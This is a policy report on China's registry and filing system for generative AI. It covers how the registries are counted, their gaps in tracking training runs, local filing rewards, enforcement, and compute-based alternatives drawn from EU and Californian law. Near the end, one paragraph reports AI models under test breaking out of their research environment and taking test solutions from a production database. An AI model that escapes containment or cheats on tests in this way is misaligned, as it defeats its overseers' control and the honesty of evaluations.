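|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium China | April 2025 | Generative tools in the algorithm registry (3,234) and entries on the newer list of generative AI services (505) | 3,739 |
| Qian | November 2025 | Generative tools in the algorithm registry and entries on the newer list | More than 6,000 |
| Pi and colleagues | November 2025 | Algorithms of all types, including recommendation feeds | 5,822 |

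Trivium added information that the CAC doesn't publish. It had DeepSeek's model assign each tool to a sector and then reviewed 500 of the assignments. It also ran automated searches of official databases to find out which owners had ties to the state, and checked a sample of the results. Trivium warns that the data contain small errors and probably some duplicates. It has 505 entries for the newer list, many more than the 346 filings of March 2025, most likely because it also counted registered applications.

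In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian used the newer list to study who develops and deploys models, and the algorithm registry to study what the leading developers offer. Part of the dataset comes from Trivium's earlier work, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with the British government's register of its own algorithms. For China, they counted 5,822 entries by type, date and company. These entries belong to 3,787 legal entities.

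The different totals fit together fairly well. About 87% of Pi and colleagues' entries, or roughly 5,080, are generative. That is about 1,850 more than Trivium found in the algorithm registry seven months earlier. The increase works out to some 260 a month, close to the pace Trivium had estimated. Adding the 1,000 or so entries that were probably on the newer list by November 2025 gives a little over 6,000, which matches Qian's total.

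### Which companies and provinces lead

Private companies account for most of the entries. Qian found that they had consistently led both the development and deployment of models since 2023. Trivium linked 834 of the 3,739 tools it examined (22%) to owners with state ties, a broad category that includes companies in which a state fund holds a small stake. The state-linked share is higher in provinces with few filings, such as Inner Mongolia (three of five tools) and Jilin (four of seven).

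The figures for state-owned companies also show why the datasets have to be kept separate. Trivium found 41 tools from China Mobile, a state telecoms company, including small products such as ringtone generators and voiceprint recognition. Qian found 3 models. A reader who compared the two counts directly might wrongly conclude that China Mobile had withdrawn most of its AI within seven months.

The ranking of private companies depends just as much on how researchers count. Trivium added up the entries of each corporate group, while Pi and colleagues counted each legal entity separately.

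| Company | Trivium: entries per group, both lists, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues: entries per legal entity, all algorithms, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| NetEase | 37 | Not in the top five |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

Alibaba has the most entries in Trivium's data but is missing from Pi and colleagues' top five, where the fifth-ranked company has 14 entries. This is probably because Alibaba files through many subsidiaries. Its logistics, food-delivery and office-software businesses each have their own entries.

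Neither ranking is a good indicator of who trains the most capable models. NetEase, which is best known for games, has 37 entries because it has put AI functions into many apps. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers of large language models, have three each in Trivium's data.

Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the entities had only one entry, and concluded that most participants are small. Many probably are, but a subsidiary of a very large company can also have a single entry. Trivium's data contained 2,353 company names, which it reduced to about 2,000 companies to allow for subsidiaries.

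Few foreign companies appear on the lists. Trivium identified 13 multinationals with 19 tools between them, or 0.5% of the total. Most had added AI to an existing business, as IKEA did with a shopping assistant. Only Canva, an Australian design company, had filed a tool for other businesses to use.

Five places account for about 80% of the entries in Trivium's data: Beijing (1,060), Guangdong (735), Shanghai (616), Zhejiang (381) and Jiangsu (186). Qian found that the same five accounted for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed. Zhejiang has only about 10% of Trivium's entries, although its capital, Hangzhou, is home to both DeepSeek and Alibaba. Officials who looked for large training runs by counting filings would pay too little attention to Zhejiang.

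### Why the counts say little about training

Since a fine-tuned model gets the same kind of entry as one trained from scratch, Qian's category of "developed" models includes both.

Trivium found the words "large model" (大模型) in 971 of its 3,739 records. It suspects that most of the 971 are lightly fine-tuned copies of base models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. This guess is plausible, since few companies can afford to pre-train a large model. If it is right, the count doesn't mean that China has hundreds of competitors to DeepSeek.

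Two models in Trivium's data show how much an entry can leave out. PengCheng Mind is a base model with 200 billion parameters from Pengcheng National Laboratory, a state research institute. MengniuGPT is a nutrition chatbot from Mengniu, a dairy company, which says it developed the product with technology partners. Both have the same kind of entry, which doesn't include PengCheng Mind's size or Mengniu's partners.

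The company that files a model may also have done little of the work to build it. The oil company PetroChina has filed Kunlun, a model with 70 billion parameters. State media report that China Mobile, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek helped develop it. Trivium examined models from central state-owned companies and concluded that only China Mobile's seemed to come from real in-house innovation.

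Apple's entry has the same problem. It names Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) as the filing company and does not mention Qwen, but an Alibaba spokesperson told Global Times that Apple would integrate Qwen into Apple Intelligence in China.

Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* names the other six phone services filed in the same batch. One, from the phone maker Nubia, has "Doubao" in its name, after ByteDance's model. The entry reveals a supplier only because the companies chose that name.

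The dates provide some indirect evidence about training. Qian found a surge in newly developed models about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The review takes two to five months, so a developer that started after R1's release had one to four months to build its model. That is enough time to fine-tune a model, but very little to collect data, secure chips and pre-train a large one. Some of the companies may have started earlier, but many of the new entries probably required little training compute.

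The label for companies that supply AI to other businesses is the best filter in the public records for finding model builders. Trivium found 1,104 tools with this label from roughly 650 companies, and considers these companies more likely to be doing advanced work than those that only offer apps to consumers. However, a company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access to it can have the same label as DeepSeek.

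### Rewards for filing

Local governments also pay companies to file, which makes the counts even harder to interpret. According to Qian, Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

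These rewards are large compared with the cost of fine-tuning. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a one-hour run on 32 chips costs $64. At the same price, the 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5.6 million, nearly eight times Xuhui's reward. A company also has to pay for staff and compliance work, but the reward could easily lead it to build and file a small fine-tuned model. The reward would rarely determine whether a laboratory pre-trains a large one.

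Rewards probably also affect where companies file, since richer districts can pay more. Qian suspects some entries reflect companies going where the incentives are best. Local officials have their own reasons to want a high count. The Beijing Municipal Government, for example, presented the city's total as the highest in the country.

Qian reports that Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for base models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. City officials who check this condition must learn how many tokens each applicant used, which the CAC's public list doesn't include. But the threshold is very low. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Unless Hangzhou has other conditions, qualifying for the reward doesn't show that a developer has carried out a large training run.

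### What happens to new versions

Providers have ten working days to report changes to the filed information, according to Pi and colleagues, but it is unclear when a new version of a model counts as a change. If the filed name is just "DeepSeek", a new version doesn't alter it. But the dossier also covers training data and safety tests, which a new version may well change, so a strict official could demand an update.

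The lists rarely show model updates. Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updating their models in 2022 and 2023, and that later versions are generally invisible. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 includes one changed filing, although the list had 1,112 services at the end of August. If each service had one important update a year and every update led to a published change, the notice would have included about 185 changes. Developers may have reported other changes that the CAC did not publish.

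Pi and colleagues found two DeepSeek entries in the algorithm registry, the oldest from June 2024. Trivium counts three, probably including one on the newer list. Qian says that a single "DeepSeek" entry covers V3, R1 and the later 2025 versions.

| Date | What DeepSeek released | What the lists showed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | | First DeepSeek entry |
| December 2024 | V3 | No separate entry |
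| January 2025 | R1 | No separate entry |
| Later in 2025 | V3.1 and V3.2 | No separate entry |
| 24 April 2026 | Preview of V4, in a Pro and a Flash version | Unclear |
| 31 July 2026 | Official V4-Flash, in a public API test | Unclear |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro-0813 | Unclear |
| October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Unclear |

The last four rows are unclear because Qian's data end in November 2025, but the press covered each of these releases. tportal's *DeepSeek predstavio novi AI model V4* describes V4 as the company's first major step since R1. Securities Times' *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版API上线公测 DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版将会尽快发布* reported the official Flash version. IT之家's *DeepSeek 官网 API 文档新增“DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813”模型* (2026) reported that the new Pro version was in DeepSeek's API documents on 12 August, before any announcement. TMTPost's *DeepSeek新模型升级，梁文锋正在为具身智能铺路？* covered the October release. Technology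 news gave far more information about DeepSeek's models than the lists did.

The V4 preview also shows that a developer doesn't always have to wait for a public notice before releasing a new model. According to ChinaZ's *DeepSeek-V4 预览版正式上线* (2026), the preview was available on DeepSeek's website, app and API the day it was released. Either DeepSeek had cleared it with officials beforehand or it relied on its existing filing.

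Products that call DeepSeek's API can change in the same way. DeepSeek let developers request a model under the general name "deepseek-chat", and when V4 came out, it pointed that name to V4-Flash. If a company had registered an app in 2025 that used this name, the app's users would have started getting answers from V4-Flash in April 2026 without any change to its code. The registration would still have correctly named DeepSeek as the model.

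ChinaZ also reported that DeepSeek published V4's weights and a technical report, so outsiders can study the model without the lists. When a developer keeps its weights and technical details private, outsiders cannot tell from the lists whether a new version came from a few hours of fine-tuning or a new pre-training run.

### What officials may know beyond the lists

Officials have the dossiers and can question developers, so they may know much of what the lists omit. Pi and colleagues found that the algorithm filing requires a company to report its product's monthly active users and every route by which users reach the algorithm. Officials could therefore rank products by number of users, which the public can't do from the lists. They still couldn't work out from those figures how much compute went into a model.

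When officials meet a developer during a model filing, they could also learn which base model it used, which version it plans to launch and whether it is training a larger model. Afterwards, a large developer probably stays in touch with the office and may mention new versions without formally changing its filing. How often this happens is unknown. Pi and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily see how officials verify what companies submit, or whether officials have the capacity to assess it.

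Officials outside the CAC also receive information about models. In October 2026, state media disclosed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for publishing their models' weights and licensing the models abroad. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, MiniMax said it had registered these technology exports with the commerce ministry for some recently released models and some it was about to release. If the ministry requires a registration for each version, it may have a more precise record of these companies' models than the CAC's public lists, and it may learn about some of them before the public does.

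## Training that never leads to a filing

A company can train a very large model in China and never file it with the CAC. This is usually legal, because the duty to file depends on offering a service to the mainland public. A company evades the requirement only if it offers such a service without filing.

Officials left most of these gaps open on purpose when they narrowed the draft of the Interim Measures. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) calls this narrowing the most significant change to the draft and describes it as a compromise by a party that wants to control what people read but also wants China to lead in AI.

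### Runs in progress and runs that fail

No developer has to tell the CAC about a training run while it is under way, so all frontier-scale pre-training in China is outside the filing system for some time. How long depends on whether the developer already has a filing. A new developer has to submit a dossier before it launches its first chatbot, perhaps a month or two after pre-training ends. A developer that already has a filing may never submit anything about a new run, because most new versions go unrecorded.

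DeepSeek-V3, which has no entry of its own on the public lists, is a documented case. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably another, because Qian found that earlier versions, such as K1.5 and K2, all came under one "Kimi" entry. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open model when Moonshot released it on 17 July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

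A training run that fails never becomes a service, so the developer never has to file anything about it. The same applies to experiments, even large ones like DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training on a model with 230 billion parameters.

The schedule for V3 gives a rough idea of how much training could go unseen. Pre-training took about 54 days, or 15% of a cluster's time in a year. The remaining 85% would be enough for more than five further runs of the same size. This is an upper limit, because DeepSeek must have needed chips for other work, such as answering users' questions. It also covers only the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's report, and the company may have had other clusters. Still, a laboratory could abandon several large runs for each model it releases without any change to its filing.

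### Models a company keeps for itself

The Article 2 exemption also covers models of any size that a company uses only in its own research or operations. Qian notes that a service built for a single business client doesn't appear in the records either. This matches the narrow reading of "the public" that Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe, although officials might not accept that reading for every client.

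DeepSeek, for example, used R1-series models to train V3 before releasing R1 to the public soon afterward.

Most developers are unlikely to keep a frontier model to themselves permanently, because they need paying customers to recover the cost of training. Cost is less of a constraint for a group the size of Alibaba or ByteDance, which could use a model to write its own software or run its own shops and feeds. It is also less of a constraint when a developer further trains an existing model. Qian reports that MiniMax spent about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. At $2 per chip-hour, this would buy about 270,000 chip-hours, a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V3. A large company could afford several internal models at that price.

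Distillation may be a more common reason to keep a large model internal. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is too expensive to offer to millions of users, so the company uses it to generate training data for a smaller model with 30 billion active parameters. Pre-training the smaller model, also on 15 trillion tokens, takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company files and releases only the smaller model, which accounts for about 9% of the pre-training compute used for the two. The larger model, probably the more capable one, has no entry, and the company has broken no filing rule.

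### Universities and the military

Universities and research institutes are exempt under Article 2 until they offer something to the public. Some do, including Pengcheng National Laboratory, which has filed its 200-billion-parameter model. Qian also found general-purpose models from Shanghai AI Lab and specialised ones such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. Many other academic models are probably research projects that never had users outside the campus.

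Few universities are likely to have thousands of chips to spare for months, so ordinary academic work probably accounts for little frontier-scale training. The large state laboratories are the exception, and they can train a model of any size without a filing. If one later opens a service, its filing doesn't show what else it has trained.

Military systems don't serve the public, so they are outside the rules for the same reason. Qian gives military research as an example of work that the registry doesn't capture. The amount of compute depends on how the armed forces get their models. Fine-tuning published weights may take only a few dozen chips for a few hours, while pre-training their own model could take as much compute as any commercial run. A commercial developer could also adapt its filed model for them without any change to its entry on the CAC's list. An outsider can't use the filings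 to tell these cases apart.

### Services offered only abroad

Whether the Interim Measures apply depends on where a model's users are, regardless of where the model was trained. A company that trains a model in Malaysia and offers it to the public in Shanghai has to file, while a company that trains one in Beijing and serves only users in Brazil does not.

Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch abroad first while they waited for a filing result at home. The gap would be temporary for those companies, but permanent for a product that a company never intends to offer in China, such as a chatbot with no Chinese version.

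The leading developers all have products in China, so they probably do little frontier-scale pre-training for foreign customers alone. They are more likely to use the same base model in both markets and fine-tune it separately for each. The foreign version would be missing from the filings, but it would account for only a small part of the compute. The commerce ministry may also know about some of these models, since DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered with it to license models abroad.

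### Open weights without a service

It is unclear whether a developer that only publishes a model's weights has to file. A laboratory that uploads a model to a download site but runs no chatbot or API doesn't generate anything for anyone, so it may not be a provider under Article 22. On this reading, the provider is the company that downloads the model and runs a chatbot with it. Mondaq's guide includes filing advice for such a company but none for the laboratory.

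A copyright case offers some support for this reading. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes how the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform partly responsible when its users generated images of Ultraman, a character licensed to another company. The platform offered LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt a larger model to a particular style or subject. The court held it responsible because it served users directly, had modified an open model for specific purposes and earned money from the results. Someone who only publishes weights does much less, and a court might treat them as a neutral supplier of technology. However, the court was deciding who had to prevent copyright infringement, not who has to file.

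An official could counter that, under the deep synthesis provisions, published weights are technical support for every product built on them. But that reading would require only an algorithm filing. Officials also seem to think they have some authority over open models. The national campaign that began in April 2026 listed poor security management of open-source models among its first seven targets, according to HK01. In its first phase, officials had nine open-source data sets taken down.

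The uncertainty matters little for the largest models as long as their developers also run services. DeepSeek published V4's weights and also offered the model as a service. Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?* reported that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 and was expected to publish its weights the following week. Both companies already had filings. A frontier model would fall into this gap only if its developer chose not to host it, and a state laboratory seems more likely to do that than a company that sells access to its models.

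### Enforcement against unfiled services

Officials have acted against many services that should have filed. The CAC's national campaigns targeted unfiled models in both 2025 and 2026. Mondaq's review of 2025, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, found that local penalties mostly concerned content safety and failures to file or register.

The table's figures for the 2025 campaign come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, and those for the two phases of the 2026 campaign come from Yicai and OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

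| Phase | AI products dealt with | Illegal items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase (results in July) | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase (results in September) | 2,400 apps | 5.6 million | 49,000 |

The number of products in the first phase quadrupled in a year. The totals cover other problems besides failure to file, and they include individual agents as well as whole apps, so the number of companies that had failed to file did not necessarily quadruple. An agent can be a small chatbot that a user sets up on a larger platform. In Shanghai alone, platforms took down about 2,700 agents in the spring of 2025, in a campaign whose targets included unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content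 on major platforms* (2025).

The CAC publishes details of only a few cases. Of ten that it released in September 2026, two were about generative AI, as reported in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026):

- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models through their APIs. It had not done a security assessment. The local office gave it a warning, ordered it to correct this and took action against the people responsible.
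- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that chatted and made images. It had not labelled its output as AI-generated or met the requirements for a security assessment. Officials took the mini-program offline.

In both cases officials cited the security assessment under the 2018 rules, and the summaries don't mention the model filing. This fits a procedure that developed in practice and has no specific legal article. The penalties were also fairly mild. Neither AI company was fined, although six of the ten companies and organisations were, mostly for poor data protection or network security.

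These two companies were app operators, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had trained a model. Companies that do train models appear in enforcement news for other reasons. UDN's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談* reports that in April 2026 the CAC reprimanded the operators of three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that in September officials told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and ERNIE to check how well they blocked content harmful to minors. The July results listed DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax as examples of companies that had improved their safeguards.

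None of the published cases concerned a developer that had pre-trained a large model and failed to file it. The CAC did not name most of the 14,000 products, and some may have belonged to such a developer. But a frontier developer would find it hard to avoid filing for long. It would need many users to earn money from an unfiled model, and a service with that many users would be easy to find. Huawei's app store also now checks specifically for filings, according to Yicai.

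The campaign did touch on training in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. The provincial internet office had companies correct safety problems in their training data. Officials can therefore use a campaign to ask about training at companies that already have a filing, although the announcement doesn't name the companies or specify what they had to disclose.

### How many models have no filing

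The best-known estimate dates back to May 2024, when the technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 large models in China. Bit Wise reported that about 45% of them had a filing, which leaves about 168 without one. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise noted that they may never have planned to put their models online.

Some of the other unfiled models were probably under review, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In its first year, the system produced about 16 filings a month. If reviews took two to five months, 32 to 80 models would have been waiting at any time. If none of the 60 academic models had applied, only about 28 to 76 models would have been unfiled for other reasons, such as internal use, sales abroad, abandoned projects or evasion. This rough calculation shows that a filing rate of 45% is compatible with very little evasion.

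China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives a newer but less useful count, reporting that Chinese organisations had released 1,509 large models by July 2025. The number of filed services rose from 346 in March 2025 to 663 at the start of December, so the July total must have been equal to between 23% and 44% of the number of models released. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 1,245 filed services in October 2026, still fewer than the number of models released by July 2025.

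One filing could cover ten or twenty released models if the count of releases includes several versions and sizes from the same family, so the two counts don't show that most Chinese models escaped the system. Neither count measures compute, and a hundred unfiled models with a few billion parameters each could matter less than one unfiled training run of V3's size.

### How much the gaps matter

There is good evidence that only a few companies in China can train a frontier model and that all of them have filed something. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba as China's frontier developers. All four have filed models, and so have ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. An official who wanted to know which companies to question about large training runs would miss few commercial developers, if any.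 The argument that the gaps in the filings hardly matter also assumes that these companies soon release what they train.

The claim that the companies soon release what they train is harder to check, because a model that a company trained and kept would not appear in a list of releases. R1 followed V3 by a month, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within a week or so of the model's release, but even many examples of prompt release couldn't show that companies release everything they train.

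The opposite view is that a filing identifies the company but not its training runs, and that companies may keep their most capable models to themselves. The evidence for the first claim is strong. An official could not tell from the single "DeepSeek" entry how many large training runs the company completed in 2025, let alone how many it abandoned.

Chinese companies must have better models internally than the public can use at least some of the time, since every new model exists inside the company before its release. The significance of this depends on how much better the internal models are and how long they stay unreleased. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. If a Chinese laboratory used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, an outsider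 who judged the laboratory by its public models would be six months out of date, about as long as the whole estimated lag. That wouldn't mean the real lag is zero, because American companies also have unreleased models. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company holds its models back for that long.

An unreleased model can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both with weakened refusals for cyberattacks. The models broke out of their research environment and took test solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Reed Smith. The filing rules would not require a Chinese developer to tell the CAC about an unreleased model before running a similar test on it.

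The first view is close to right for the CAC's own purpose. A model can't spread banned content to the public until the public can use it, so a content regulator loses little by waiting for the launch. The second view is more accurate for an official who wants to supervise large training runs. The filings would give that official a good list of companies, but the list wouldn't distinguish a company in the middle of an enormous run from one using its chips only to answer users' questions. It could also miss a state or military laboratory that has enough chips for such a run but has never offered a public service.

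## How the duty could be moved from release to training

To learn about a large run before it ends, officials would need a reporting duty that starts with training. The European Union and California have taken a step toward this by using training compute to decide which developers have obligations.

### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from products. Under Article 51, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's strictest class, models with systemic risk. The count is cumulative and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a developer can't leave out the stages that Chinese filings tend to miss.

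The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The drafters reasoned that developers set aside chips long in advance and therefore know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission then decides.

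Two weeks can be a large part of a training run. With ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and the same utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 16 days. A developer that realised only on the first day that it would cross the threshold could wait until the run was nearly over before reporting it.

The Act also regulates training less than the threshold suggests. Its duties fall on providers who place models on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A recital adds that a model used only for internal processes can be exempt if it isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A laboratory that never planned to release its model could therefore argue that it had no obligations to the Commission.

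California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 goes further than the EU or China on internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. But the law doesn't require developers to report that a training run has started or how much compute it used.

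| | China's model filing | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of public services that meet the public-opinion condition | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| When | Before launch | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will | At release; about every three months for internal use; within 15 days for serious incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
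| What | The dossier, with test accounts | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and any argument against the classification | A published safety framework and release report; risk summaries and incident reports to the state |
| Penalty | Warning or order to correct; suspension of the service in serious cases; fines where other laws provide for them | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

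Zhang and colleagues describe a New York law similar to California's, and Merits & Tree reports that Illinois went further in July 2026 by adding a yearly audit by an independent third party. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check a compute figure that a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust.

China could not simply copy the EU's or California's compute threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's, so neither would have applied to a model that many people considered close to the frontier when it came out.

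### What could change in Chinese law

A national AI law would be the obvious place for a duty tied to training, but China doesn't have one yet. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for better AI governance. The next day a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on the law. Merits & Tree expect the law to clarify rules on technical approaches, data use and liability. Their summary of the announcement doesn't mention training compute or unreleased models, and it is still largely unclear what the law would cover.

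The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Article 20, as quoted in Merits & Tree's January newsletter, commits the state to building training-data resources and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article contains no duty to report training data or computing power, although a ministry that wanted to write one could probably cite the part about risk monitoring.

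Recent regulation has mostly moved in the opposite direction, towards particular uses of AI. On 15 July 2026, the CAC and four other agencies brought in rules for human-like companion services, covering matters such as emotional dependence and the protection of minors. Merits & Tree sees this as regulation extending from base models and algorithms to the products people use. An agency busy with companion chatbots may not want to oversee data centres as well.

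The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is closer in subject because it covers catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues report that it proposes grading risks by application scenario, scale and level of intelligence. "Scale" here probably means how widely people use a system, so it wouldn't be a compute threshold. "Level of intelligence" could apply to a model before anyone uses it, but someone would have to measure it.

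A draft AI law published by a group of Chinese legal scholars in March 2024 would class base models as "critical AI" once they reach an unspecified level of computing power, parameters or use. A separate model law, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list", so a laboratory could need permission before it had a service to offer. Neither text is an official draft, and the government can use or ignore any part of them.

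Zhang and colleagues instead propose that regulators require frontier developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model turns out to have certain dangerous capabilities. They place this requirement in the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency-response law. The state's emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so the proposal fits an existing official framework outside content control. Under a safety policy, officials would learn that a training run had started only if the developer had committed to notifying them.

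Voluntary commitments in China differ in how early they apply. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged in December 2024 to assess models before making them public, roughly when the filing duty arises, and to test them throughout their life. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 covers an earlier stage. It recommends that developers predict a model's capabilities before building it, using scaling laws, which relate performance to model size, data and compute. A developer that follows this advice already has to work out its planned compute and could give officials the same figure.

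### Peking University's form

Peking University's form for campus projects may be the closest thing to a Chinese training register. Its instructions limit the deployment section to projects that already offer a service, but don't limit the sections on chips and training data this way. A team halfway through pre-training would therefore report its chips and tokens, even if nobody outside the team could use the model. The form also has a box for joint projects with companies, so it could cover some commercial work.

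It is unclear who ordered the form. In November 2025 Peking University's cybersecurity and IT office reported that it was leading work on safety rules for large models. The form is dated May 2026 and is on that office's website. It may well have come out of this work, but no public document connects the two. The office's Chinese short name, 网信办, is also the usual short name for the CAC, so a reader could easily mistake an internal university project for an order from the regulator. No other institution seems to have published a similar form.

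The form is a small precedent, because a university can question its own staff about their work without any legal basis in the Interim Measures, while the CAC can't do the same to a company that has no public service. But it does weaken the practical objection that developers can't describe a model until it is finished.

### Extra compute fields

The least demanding change would be to add a few fields to the model filing. The most useful fields would be the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens including repeats, and the base model's filing number. Officials could then estimate the compute behind each filed model and distinguish companies that pre-train models from those that fine-tune them.

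The EU similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to document the number of parameters, the compute and the training time, among other things, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open models without systemic risk are exempt. A field on China's filing form would go further in that officials would get the answer from every applicant without having to request it.

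The duty would add little work for companies, probably a few minutes for most applicants. Engineers need the parameter and token counts to plan a run, so a developer that pre-trained its own model already has them. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model could give the base model's name and tick a box for compute below, say, 10²² FLOP.

Developers would worry more about secrecy. Many don't publish their parameter counts, which a competitor could use to estimate costs. But the dossier already contains test accounts and a list of data sources, which are also sensitive. This version of the form could also leave out chips, so it wouldn't expose smuggled hardware.

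Article 19 of the Interim Measures already lets officials ask about the scale of training data, so it would be hard to argue that the token field exceeds the CAC's remit. Parameter counts are less clearly covered, though they could perhaps come under the article's reference to how an algorithm works. The article doesn't mention chips or compute. Officials developed the model filing through practice, so they could probably add the fields without a new law. Applicants need a filing number, so few would refuse to answer.

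The main weakness is that the figures would still arrive only with a filing, after pre-training or not at all.

### Compulsory refiling of major versions

A second change would require developers to file again for each major version. Officials would then have separate records for DeepSeek's V3 and V4 instead of one entry called "DeepSeek". With the compute fields, they could also track how fast each laboratory's training runs were growing.

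The hard part is defining a major version. A new pre-training run clearly counts as one. For further training of an existing model, officials could borrow from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V3, a third is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count would have to be cumulative to stop a developer from splitting a big update into small ones. Three updates of 4 × 10²³ FLOP each would together exceed the threshold, although none would alone.

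Even this definition would have a serious gap. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, and probably used only a small fraction of the original compute. A compute rule would have treated R1 as a minor update, even though it was much better at reasoning than V3 and affected the industry far more than most new pre-training runs do. Officials would need a second test, such as a large improvement on a fixed set of benchmarks.

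Refiling would be a much greater burden than extra fields, mainly because of the time it takes. GMT8 Press reports that filings in Beijing take two months on average, which is tolerable for a company's first product. DeepSeek released four versions or previews in the V4 series between late April and mid-October 2026. If all four had counted as major and been reviewed one after another, the reviews would have taken eight months, longer than the whole period. Refiling would also strain the offices, which complete about 130 filings every two months. One major version per service per year would add about 185 filings in the same time.

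Repeating the full review for every new version therefore makes little sense. Providers already have ten working days to report changes to the filed information, and officials could have them report major versions the same way, with the compute fields attached. Officials would then retest only the versions that worried them. A developer could launch in the meantime, which would remove most of the delay, but officials might find a problem after millions of people had started using the model.

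The CAC could easily justify this change as content regulation, because a new version can answer political questions differently from the one officials tested. If any of the three changes happens for reasons unrelated to training compute, it will probably be this one.

Refiling would still say nothing about models that a company keeps for internal use or runs that it abandons.

### Notice before a large run

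The most demanding change would require a developer to notify officials before it starts a training run above a certain size. The notice could give the developer's name, the planned compute, the location, and the start and end dates. Only this change would cover runs that fail and models that are never released. It could also apply to state laboratories and universities, though the armed forces would almost certainly be exempt.

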